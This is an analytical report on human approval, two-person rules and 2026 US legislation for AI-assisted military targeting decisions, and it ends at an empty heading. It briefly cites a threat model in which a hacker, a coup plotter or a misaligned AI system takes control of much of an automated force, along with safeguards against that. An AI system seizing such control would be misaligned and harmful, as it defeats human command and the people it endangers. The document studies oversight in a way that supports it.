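# Human Approval and Two-Person Rules for AI-Assisted Military Decisions to Kill

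## How a strike is decided, and where AI and human approval come in

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and judging the result. Over roughly the past decade, armed forces have started using AI for this, mostly as software that sorts surveillance data, picks out possible targets and ranks them for someone to consider. When critics ask what happens if the software is wrong, governments usually answer that a person approves every strike. US commanders have repeatedly given troops and the public that assurance, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

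Several proposals would make human approval more demanding. One would require two people to agree before anyone is killed. Others would write the approver's duties into law, require regular audits, or hold every government agency to a single policy. These proposals could achieve more or less depending on what the approver does and how much other people and machines have decided before the approver is asked.

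### One planned strike, from start to finish

Suppose an air force suspects that its enemy stores rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a city. The US military's targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the process from suspicion to bomb damage into six phases. Other countries divide it differently, but the tasks are much the same.

In the first phase, the commander sets objectives, here to reduce rocket fire. In the second, target development, analysts gather satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted calls, and build a file on where the warehouse is, what it does for the enemy and why hitting it would help. Someone then proposes attacking the warehouse, a step called target nomination. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* gives the next steps, in order, as vetting, validation, listing and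 prioritization. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate. Validation tests whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may shoot. Staff also check the location against a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

The third phase matches weapons to the target. Planners estimate the blast and how many civilians it would reach, and they may choose a smaller bomb or a night attack to reduce that number. Formal approval comes in the fourth phase, when the commander or a delegated officer decides whether to strike and assigns forces. A military lawyer advises but does not normally decide. Rules of engagement often require a more senior officer's approval if the estimate of civilian deaths passes a set threshold. In the fifth phase, a crew plans and flies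 the mission, and can still call it off if children appear in the yard. The sixth phase, combat assessment, examines whether the warehouse was destroyed, whether it held rockets, and who died.

AI now enters at several of these points, most heavily in the second phase. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* describes two kinds of AI. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme running since at least 2017, uses computer vision to recognise objects in images. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, is a newer addition that analyses the intelligence such systems produce. An unnamed official said that staff give it a list of potential targets and ask it to set priorities and make recommendations, which people then review. Software can also help to match weapons to targets and to compare images from before and after a strike. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage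 militaire*, reported from internal documents seen by Bloomberg that the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, opening the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

So "a human approves" is shorthand for a chain of people: analysts, vetters, planners, a lawyer, a commander and a crew. The warehouse is reviewed many times, but most of these people work from the same file. If the file does not show that the rockets left a year ago and a furniture dealer moved in, the lawyer and the commander can both do their jobs properly and still approve the attack. The early work therefore matters a great deal. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, drew attention to a Pentagon manual that warns, in bold type, that careless target development could cause strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

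Militaries use deliberate targeting for targets that will still be there tomorrow, such as a warehouse, so staff can take their time. In dynamic targeting, which is used for targets of opportunity such as a launcher that has just come out of a tunnel, staff have only hours or minutes to do the same tasks.

### Software that recommends, and weapons that select

A decision support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a human to decide on. It does not fire weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, is arguably an autonomous weapon system because it searches for radar transmitters and dives on them.

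*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon operates only during a mission, and if it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it may attack the bus at once. Decision support operates across the whole targeting cycle, and its mistakes kill only if people act on them, so the safeguard depends on a person noticing the mistake. Blanchard and Bruun acknowledge that the distinction can blur, depending on how a force uses the system. An officer who accepts every recommendation within seconds has in practice turned decision support into something close to an autonomous weapon.

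Debates about the human role usually refer to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each target before it is attacked. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets unsupervised. Which arrangement applies is partly a matter of policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Its maker, Anduril, markets it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator made the final decision on each target.

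A finer scale comes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adopt it with slight changes:

| Level | Division of work | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| L2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them | In the loop |
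| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve before the attack | In the loop |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks; a supervising person can abort | On the loop |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks, following goals fixed at activation | Out of the loop |

The phrase "human in the loop" covers the first three rows, which describe quite different jobs. Someone choosing among ten candidate buildings has to examine and compare them, while someone shown one building and an "approve" button can approve it just because they find nothing to object to. A government that promises human approval commits itself to L3 at minimum.

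### What the law of war requires of the person deciding

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, does not mention AI, and it places its duties on people. Three principles govern an attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. The warehouse is a civilian object and may not be attacked unless its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for comparing the two, which is a large part of why lawyers insist on human judgment here.

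The principle of precaution bears most directly on approval. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose means and methods that limit civilian harm. Someone must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its doctrine accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

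"Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, so the duty requires less when time is short. The word also leaves open how far an officer may rely on software. If the program rates the warehouse as a rocket store with high confidence, reading that rating might count as verification, or the rating might be just the claim that needs verifying. Blanchard and Bruun treat the permissible degree of reliance as unsettled for both kinds of system.

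The law also judges people who decide on strikes by the information reasonably available to them at the time. An officer who orders the bombing of a furniture store after honest and diligent checks may have broken no rule, even though the people inside are killed. A procedure can therefore satisfy the law without preventing the deaths it exists to prevent.

### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

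The main US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012. A White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to review and update the directive, and the department does not appear to have published a replacement for the January 2023 text.

That text requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must undergo realistic testing and legal review. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, and the military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise that judgment. Anyone who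 authorises or operates the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some defensive systems that an operator supervises.

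The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. A 2018 government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls the word "a flexible term" and rejects any fixed level of judgment for every context. Specialists interpret the term differently. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) says that in practice people must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system. The Congressional Research Service reads the standard more loosely, as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. An article in War on the Rocks adds that the directive does not require a human in the loop and that its drafters left those words out on purpose. The text favours the looser reading because it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that need no further human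 input once activated.

The standard gives the officer with the warehouse file no minimum time per target, no list of what the officer must see, and no limit on how many nominations one person may approve in a day. It is also not always clear how much a single approval covers. An operator may approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks down one by one under the original approval.

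The directive constrains decision-support software even less. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that turns intelligence into a ranked list of buildings is, on the ordinary reading, not a weapon. This is arguable, because the directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary, and software tied closely to one weapon might count as part of it. That would add little oversight, because a weapon whose software finds, cues and prioritises targets still counts as semi-autonomous, and so escapes senior review, as long as an operator decides what to engage. The directive's central requirement is also about design. The system must allow human judgment, which it can do even if nobody has time to exercise it. Just Security attributes the gap to a policy centred on the weapon at a time when AI is shaping what happens before and after anyone fires,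 as the war in Iran has shown. A House bill would extend the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### The rival standard: meaningful human control

Many other governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013 as a proposed legal requirement for individual attacks. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard based on that phrase or on the similar "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The US delegation rejected the word "control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute, the US argues that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that no single threshold suits both a ship's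 defence against incoming drones and a munition loitering over a city, and that fixed rules would slow US forces against enemies who ignore those rules.

Those who favour meaningful human control also have a problem with ambiguity, as Amoroso and Tamburrini admit, because agreement among states does not extend to what "meaningful" requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini start with the human's role. The person must be able to stop unlawful attacks, be answerable for the result, and make the decision as a moral agent. They conclude that, by default, people should select targets themselves or choose among a program's suggestions (L1 or L2). Approving a program's single selection (L3) would be an exception for certain cases, including planned attacks on known military objectives. Supervision with a veto (L4) might be enough for systems like Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and full autonomy (L5)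 would never be acceptable.

The exception for planned attacks is based on the assumption that humans have already made the targeting decisions during planning. Decision-support software weakens that assumption. If software picked out the warehouse and ranked it during planning, the final approval may be the first time a person seriously considers whether to attack it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. The officer may approve the warehouse because the program rates it highly, passing over a photograph in the file that shows sofas on the loading dock. The officer may also overlook the clinic next door because the program did not mark it. Relying on a machine is not in itself a bias, and may be sensible when the tool is usually right. It becomes a bias when the officer keeps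 relying on the machine despite visible evidence against it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias can reduce the human to a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations. The signature in the record would be the same whether the officer had approved passively or studied every image.

Human approval prevents wrongful deaths only if the approver refuses some strikes, most of the strikes they refuse are against mistaken targets, and people earlier in the process don't become careless because they know someone will check their work. A signature alone doesn't show that these conditions are met.

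## What a two-person rule for lethal decisions would require

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to each agree before an action can go ahead. In the warehouse case, the officer with the file could order the strike only if a colleague with the power to refuse also agreed. That colleague might notice the sofas on the loading dock if the first approver was tired and missed them. But both may miss them if they read the same summary in the same hurry, so the rule's effect depends on details that its advocates have mostly left open.

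### Who has proposed one

Explicit proposals for a two-person rule are rare and recent. The clearest is one of five draft procedures for units that receive AI recommendations, published in 2026 in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. The article calls it the "second pair of eyes rule" and defines it as "a second-authority requirement for AI-recommended strikes above a defined threshold". The threshold could be based on the category of collateral damage estimate (the forecast of harm to civilians and their property), the probability of civilian harm, or whether an allied force supplied the recommendation. Each unit would decide the second authority's rank and role, the longest delay the check may cause, and the record it must leave. The article offers the rule as an example for units to try, not as doctrine.

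Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, arrives at the idea from a different concern, that control of a large force could end up with a handful of people or machines at the top. This could happen as autonomous systems replace officers and soldiers who could question or refuse an order. A hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI system could then take control of much of the force at once. Torges borrows safeguards from nuclear command. Some authenticate orders, some limit how much of the force any one commander or machine can reach, and some test the orders, for instance by requiring "more than one party to commit the force". Torges expects militaries to adopt authentication and limits on reach fairly willingly, because these protect the commander's control. A requirement for a second party meets more resistance because it constrains the commander, who usually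 has to agree to its adoption.

No armed force appears to have adopted a two-person rule for AI-assisted strikes, and no bill before the US Congress appears to propose one. The 2026 bills concern the quality of human judgment or the human's power to intervene. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) refers to the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force. Senator Chris Coons's bill (2026) would sort systems into two "levels of human judgment", which are unrelated to the number of people involved. Another bill would require a second source of information, but not a second person. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the defense authorization text that a Senate committee approved on 10 June as emphasising human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while largely endorsing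 lethal autonomous weapons.

Outside groups have mostly not asked for a two-person rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a coalition letter to the armed services committees, sets the minimum at "a human operator" making the decision. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think tank memo, recommends human accountability, research on reliability, purchasing standards and training, but not a second approver.

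### The nuclear model

The phrase "two-person rule" comes from the handling of nuclear weapons. The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or to certain critical components. Each must be able to tell if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised.

That last condition makes the standard for a second person quite demanding. Both people must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, in which the military screens their background, health and conduct, then monitors them for drinking, debt or distress that might make them unreliable. Both must also know the task, so a guard with a spotless record who cannot tell one cable from another does not count as the second person for a technician working on a warhead.

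For launch, the military adds physical barriers. Two officers staff each underground control centre for Minuteman missiles. They keep the materials for authenticating an order in a safe with two locks, and neither officer can open both. The crew receives the code that unlocks the missiles only with the launch order. To launch, the officers must operate separate switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second control centre normally also has to send its own launch command, and other centres can block a command they did not expect. For weapons with code locks, the services can split a code so that nobody knows all of it.

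These arrangements protect against one person acting without authority, such as a thief, a saboteur or an officer having a breakdown. The services have sometimes failed at even the simpler checks on handling weapons. The arrangements do not require two people to agree on the decision to attack. The president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval, and the launch crew checks only that the order is genuine, not whether the president had good reasons for it.

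### A false target that everyone believes

A two-person rule would not stop a genuine order based on false information. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, discuss what happens if AI in a nuclear early-warning system reports missiles that do not exist. A government that believes the report might retaliate in good faith, with every code matching and every officer loyal. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, observes that when people ask for a human in the nuclear loop, they probably have in mind Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who, acting alone, disbelieved a computer's report of American missiles in 1983.

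Most mistaken targets in conventional war result from bad information. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a US military inquiry reportedly found that the United States was responsible for the strike that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, and that it had relied on outdated targeting data. Nobody in that account acted without authorization, and a second officer who checked the same data would have found it just as convincing.

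The nuclear rule is therefore a poor template for targeting, even though the name comes from it. The second person can stop a rogue colleague simply by being honest and withholding a key, but to stop an honest mistake they have to know something the first person doesn't, or read the same evidence differently. A second check adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first. Torges's proposal fits the nuclear template well because it is largely about illegitimate orders. The Australian proposal concerns bad recommendations that an honest commander might accept, so the second person has to investigate.

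### The EU's rule for biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, offers a closer model from civilian law. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software picks out people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. It does not cover a fingerprint reader that only confirms a person's claimed identity. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

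This closely resembles targeting, because a machine proposes that someone is the person on the list, and an innocent person suffers if the machine is wrong. The drafters also directed the two people to check whether the match is correct, which the nuclear rule does not require, rather than whether anyone has the authority to act on it.

The requirement is weaker than it looks, though. "Separately" does not clearly mean that the second verifier must be unaware of the first one's verdict. The Act's preamble allows the system's own operator to be one of the two, and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record the separate checks. Article 14(5) also waives the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty, if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

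Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would require two people to confirm a face recognition match if a stadium were looking for a banned fan, but it would not require anyone to confirm one if an air force were looking for a man on a strike list.

### Why existing sign-offs are not a two-person rule

Targeting already involves far more than two people, as officers may object, but analysts, lawyers and commanders answer different questions. The analyst identifies the target, the lawyer judges whether the force may lawfully attack it if the analyst is right, and the commander decides whether the attack is worth making. Usually only the commander's agreement is required, and each person sees what earlier people concluded. Under a two-person rule aimed at mistaken targets, two people would answer the same question,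 whether the target matches its description in the file, and either could stop the strike.

A lawyer could partly fill that role. The Cove's draft procedures give the legal officer five questions to put to the commander. One is whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on the verification the unit holds, "independent of the AI". A lawyer who insisted on an answer would be testing the facts as well as the law. But in the article's opening scenario, the commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally and the lawyer has thirty seconds to advise, which leaves little time for such testing.

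Sign-offs by senior officials also differ in that they apply to systems and uses. Responsible Statecraft reports that a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior Pentagon leaders to sign off before the military used AI for "high-consequence" purposes such as lethal targeting, and to notify Congress. The three officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 have a similar job. They may ask good questions about the software, but they will never see the file on a particular target, such as the warehouse.

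### What the rule would have to settle

A workable rule must specify which decisions it covers. Covering every strike would be simple but burdensome. The Australian proposal uses a threshold, but a threshold based on expected civilian harm is unreliable because the estimate comes from the same file as the target. If the file labels the furniture dealer's building a "rocket store", planners will count the people in neighbouring houses but leave out the dealer's staff and customers. The estimate may then be too low to require a second approver, and the rule would skip some of the strikes where the file is most wrong. Triggers that do not depend on the file's conclusion would work better, such as the allied-recommendation trigger. The age of the newest photograph or a recent software update could also serve as triggers. The Cove's separate "bias-flag" procedure would use a recent update only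 to change the paperwork and the review after the strike.

The rule must also define what one approval covers, which Directive 3000.09 leaves unclear. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, accepted that one human authorisation may cover a group of targets. Under that approach, two officers could satisfy a two-person rule by signing a list of sixty buildings, even if neither had looked at some of them.

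The second check could come at target development, where most of the factual claims enter, rather than at the final approval, when the file is complete and the aircraft may be waiting. Two definitions now before Congress cover that earlier stage. Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (U.S. Senate, 2026) counts "intelligence support to lethal targeting" as a high-consequence use. The House text that Air & Space Forces Magazine describes would require guidelines for systems used in target development and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets), as well as for those that recommend an attack. Neither provision is a two-person rule, but someone drafting one could borrow the wording.

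Asking a second person to "confirm the target" leaves unclear what, if anything, they should check. Sari (2026), writing about autonomous weapons, usefully divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and individuating it, which means establishing that this particular object is the one in question. For the warehouse, the second reviewer would ask what evidence exists, how old and trustworthy it is, whether storing rockets there makes the building a military objective, and whether the coordinates belong to that building or the one behind it.

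**Chain of command.** Two officers under the same commander share a workload and priorities, and the commander evaluates them both. Amoroso and colleagues, in their 2026 chapter, describe how pressure from superiors can push reviewers to match the machine's pace, and how units can come to reward the number of targets approved.

 

Amoroso and colleagues' account implies that a reviewer from another command, or from an ally, would feel less of this pressure. But an outside review would delay decisions, and the reviewer may not know the area. Commanders would also probably resist, for the reason Torges gives: an outside veto takes away some of their control.

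In an independent check, the second reviewer doesn't see the first reviewer's verdict and, in the strong form, works from different data. Hiding the verdict is easy if the software supports it. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain in a chapter with Mauri that this might matter because people's judgments tend to stay close to whatever starting point they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. A colleague's approval is one such starting point, especially if the colleague outranks the reviewer. The machine's confidence score is another, so a fully blind review would also hide the score until the reviewer had reached a view.

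To catch a stale file, the second reviewer needs the raw data behind the summary, including the dated photographs and intercepts, and preferably something the first reviewer did not use. A rule that only requires two people to approve does not guarantee this. Small Wars Journal (2026) repeats a *New Yorker* report that a person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it, and a colleague could satisfy such a rule by making four more clicks on the same screen. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing, because nobody can inspect the software's reasoning. That is a fair description of a neural network's internal workings, but it is less true of the material that went into the network. As long as the system keeps that material attached to the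 nomination, a reviewer can examine it and notice, for example, that the newest photograph is three years old, without understanding the network.

**Disagreement.** The simplest arrangement lets either person stop the strike, just as either launch officer can prevent a launch by not turning a switch. A senior officer could instead settle disputes, or the commander could overrule the reviewer and record why, which would reduce the reviewer's veto to advice. Under The Cove's proposal of a maximum delay, the second reviewer's role depends on what happens when time runs out. The reviewer is in the loop if the strike then lapses, but only on the loop if it goes ahead. The rule would also need to protect officers who refuse, since they may expect much more blame for wrongly overriding the software than for wrongly following it.

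**Self-defence.** Any workable rule would exempt some defensive fire, because a ship's crew cannot convene two reviewers while a missile is seconds away. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes a more modest proposal, a five-second minimum for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, and even this would exclude time-critical defensive systems and let operational commanders waive the minimum. A general exemption for "self-defence" would be much harder to confine than one for shooting down incoming missiles. The US military described its drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 as self-defence against an imminent threat, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Jamming may also make a distant reviewer unreachable just when a commander wants to fire, and a rule that lets the commander proceed alone would then stop requiring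 a second person under fairly ordinary wartime conditions.

### How many people it would take

US Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 Iran war. Responsible Statecraft concludes that people cannot verify targets fast enough to sustain that rate. Whether that is right depends on how long each verification takes.

Suppose 1,000 nominations arrive in 24 hours and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each. That comes to 10,000 minutes, or about 167 person-hours, which 14 people on 12-hour shifts could cover. Two reviewers for each nomination would double it to about 333 person-hours and 28 people. Longer reviews raise the numbers in proportion:

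| Time per review | One reviewer per nomination | Two reviewers per nomination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167 person-hours, 14 people | 333 person-hours, 28 people |
| 1 hour | 1,000 person-hours, 84 people | 2,000 person-hours, 167 people |
| 4 hours | 4,000 person-hours, 334 people | 8,000 person-hours, 667 people |

These figures are minimums because they assume that nominations arrive evenly, that reviewers need no time for meals, briefings or days off, and that the unit has enough people with the right clearances and training. There will also be more nominations than strikes if reviewers refuse any. However, a force that plans a campaign in advance can review many of its fixed targets in the preceding weeks, though it would then have to check that nothing had changed. The opening day may also be unusually busy. A sworn Pentagon declaration quoted by Just Security gives a figure of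 2,000 targets within 96 hours. At that average of 500 a day, 14 people could give each target two ten-minute reviews.

A military the size of the American one could easily supply 28 reviewers a day, so a shortage of staff is a weak reason to reject a two-person rule with ten-minute reviews. The time limit is a harder problem. Ten minutes may be long enough for a reviewer to notice an old date on a photograph or a clinic next door, but requesting a new drone flight over the warehouse, waiting for the pictures and asking an analyst who knows the district would take hours. That is too long when the target is a launcher that has just come out of a tunnel.

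## What the 2026 US bills would require of the person who approves

In 2026, members of the US Congress introduced at least six bills on human authority over military AI. Each would leave approval with one person or one chain of command. None appears to set a minimum time for the decision or a maximum number of targets per approver. The bills differ on whether the person must approve each target or only be able to stop the weapon, what the person must know first, and whether the rules cover decision-support systems.

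Supporters want a statute because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, Directive 3000.09, without a vote in Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and two other advocacy groups made this point in a letter to the armed services committees on 3 June. The groups asked for a human decision on each target, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". They also quoted Vice President J.D. Vance, who had told Air Force Academy graduates a few days earlier that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines".

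### Six bills and one proposal

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* is the narrowest of the bills. According to her office's summary, it would ban the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, conduct domestic mass surveillance, or run lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, covers a wider range of "high-consequence" uses. Senator Mark Kelly followed on 4 June with the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

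On 8 June Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which would make a designated commander answerable for each use of force. The same day, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act*, which puts more emphasis on testing and certification. The most specific duty for an approver is in Representative Don Beyer's House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. Its 15 July text would require the approver to check each target against a second source. ARI's five-second minimum is a think-tank proposal, not a bill.

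| Proposal | What a person must do | Time and information | Exempt or open to waiver | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Exercise appropriate judgment over lethal autonomous weapons | No set time; nothing on operators' understanding | Secretary of defense may waive in extraordinary circumstances if the machine errs no more than people do | Lethal autonomous use without that judgment or a waiver |
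| Gillibrand | Answer for each high-consequence use, alone or as part of a chain | No set time; training, and access to the basis for outputs where feasible | Autonomous weapons ban spares semi-autonomous weapons and some local defence | Deployment without senior written approval or an identified decision-maker |
| Kelly | Be able to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force | No set time; training, system status and decision logic | Interception of incoming threats under human supervision | Fielding an unsupervised autonomous weapon without certification |
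| Schiff | Control, and answer for, each engagement or class of engagements | No set time; live feedback on the system and its data | Some systems skip the senior review | Use without a designated commander, or new target selection after contact is lost |
| Coons and Reed | Exercise the level of judgment set for the system's category | No set time; some understanding of the system | Some supervised systems judged "safer and more reliable", if Congress does not object | Fielding a covered system without the required review |
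| Beyer | Oversee or approve lethal use and check each target | No set time; a second source, for the first five years | Missile defence and other interception of weapons | A strike with no responsible person identified or no second-source check |
| ARI | Decide before an autonomous lethal engagement | At least five seconds | Time-critical defence; commanders may waive, with notice to Congress | A faster engagement without an exclusion or waiver |

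### Who would carry the duty

Almost every clause in the bills instructs the secretary of defense, who would then have to write the procedures that officers follow. An officer who approved the warehouse strike after a glance at the screen would be at fault only if those procedures required more than a glance. The bills by Gillibrand, Kelly and Beyer contain no penalty for careless approval. Military law already punishes service members who disobey lawful regulations, so a new regulation could change how officers work if it were precise enough for violations to be punished.

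Schiff's bill comes closest to putting the duty on a particular officer. The secretary would have to identify a designated commander for each engagement "or class of engagements", and that commander would be accountable under military and international law however much AI contributed to the choice of target.

However, the HALO Act defines the designated commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer" in the chain of command with authority over the system. Read literally, this could mean a general several levels above the officer who has the warehouse file. The general would be answerable for a class of strikes without having read any of the files. This might still help, because a general whose career is at stake has a reason to give subordinates enough time and staff. But a general who relied in good faith on an outdated file might not have broken any rule, which would weaken that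 incentive.

Gillibrand's version is less strict about who is accountable. It would require the secretary to identify an accountable decision-maker "or accountable chain of decision-makers" for each high-consequence application. A chain could include the analyst, the lawyer and the commander, which is roughly the current arrangement. After a bad strike, each of them could say that someone else was supposed to check the photographs.

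### Approving a target, or being able to stop a weapon

Kelly's bill would not require anyone to approve a target. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the operational context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. Someone on the loop, who supervises the weapon without approving each target, could do all of this. The bill's design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several of them, including the means to intervene, apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company that builds a missile without a radio link could argue that intervention is not appropriate given the design. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any unsupervised autonomous weapon before fielding, so much would depend on how strictly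 that official read the definition.

Slotkin's ban depends on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it would carry the directive's ambiguity into law. Her office says the aim is to ensure that humans set the "left and right parameters" for lethal force. A commander who draws a box on a map and lets a drone swarm hunt for tanks inside it has arguably done that. Coons and Reed's bill would have the department sort systems by how much human judgment each needs to limit the risk to life. The department would at least have to write down an answer for each category, though it would decide what that answer is.

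Beyer's bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for a decision to use a system with lethal intent. Because of the "or", the department could choose oversight alone. The next clause is much stricter because it would require the commander or operator to verify "any target" of the system, which is difficult without looking at each one.

Whether these requirements apply to the warehouse depends on how each bill treats decision support. Slotkin's lethal-force clause covers autonomous weapons, so it does not apply to a ranked list of buildings. Schiff's bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets, but, like the directive, it would probably not cover a stand-alone program that only produces a list. Gillibrand's bill does not have this gap, because it lists "target recommendation for lethal operations" among the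 uses it covers. Beyer's applies to any use of force "involving" an AI-enabled system. It does not define such a system, but software that nominated the target would presumably count.

### What the approver would have to know

Gillibrand's bill would require the decision-maker to have training on how the application fails and, "to the extent technically feasible", access to the information necessary to understand the basis for its significant outputs. A strict reading of the clause would entitle the officer to see the dated photographs behind the software's score for the warehouse, even if nobody can explain the score. The same section would require the "practical ability" to pause or override the application, which is stronger than formal authority. An officer with ninety seconds and no other source of information has the authority to refuse but little practical ability to know when to do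 so. Each requirement applies only "as appropriate to the application", which weakens both clauses.

The clause that best addresses an out-of-date file is in Schiff's bill, which would give operators timely feedback on the system's status, including "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs". For the warehouse, the display might warn that the newest photograph was three years old. Unfortunately, this is also the bill that probably does not cover stand-alone targeting software. It would also require operators to analyse a system's output for compliance with the law of war. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) identifies this requirement as an exception among bills that otherwise concentrate on technical proficiency.

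Kelly's bill focuses more on the approver's skill. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets and assessing threats by hand, and could report doubts about a system or its controls "without fear of reprisal". The tests are meant to keep operators effective when the autonomous system fails, but they would also help with approval. An officer who has never had to find a rocket store in photographs has little basis for disagreeing with software that identifies one. A separate bill from Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton would have the department study whether working with AI erodes such skills.

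Only Beyer's bill specifies what kind of source the approver must use to verify a target. For five years after enactment, the approver would have to verify each target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". It is unclear whether "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence" applies to the secondary source as well as the data. If it applies only to the data, the approver could check one AI product against another. "Not exclusively" is also a weak requirement, because an AI summary that an analyst had lightly edited would meet it.

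Even read strictly, the clause would not require an independent check in the strong sense. The satellite photograph that the software analysed was not made by AI, so an officer could comply by opening it. This would catch software that had mistaken a water tank for a missile, or a chatbot that had invented an intelligence report, but not a photograph that was once accurate and is now out of date. To catch an error like the one reported at Minab, the clause would need to require a source that is recent as well as not made by AI.

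### Slotkin's error test

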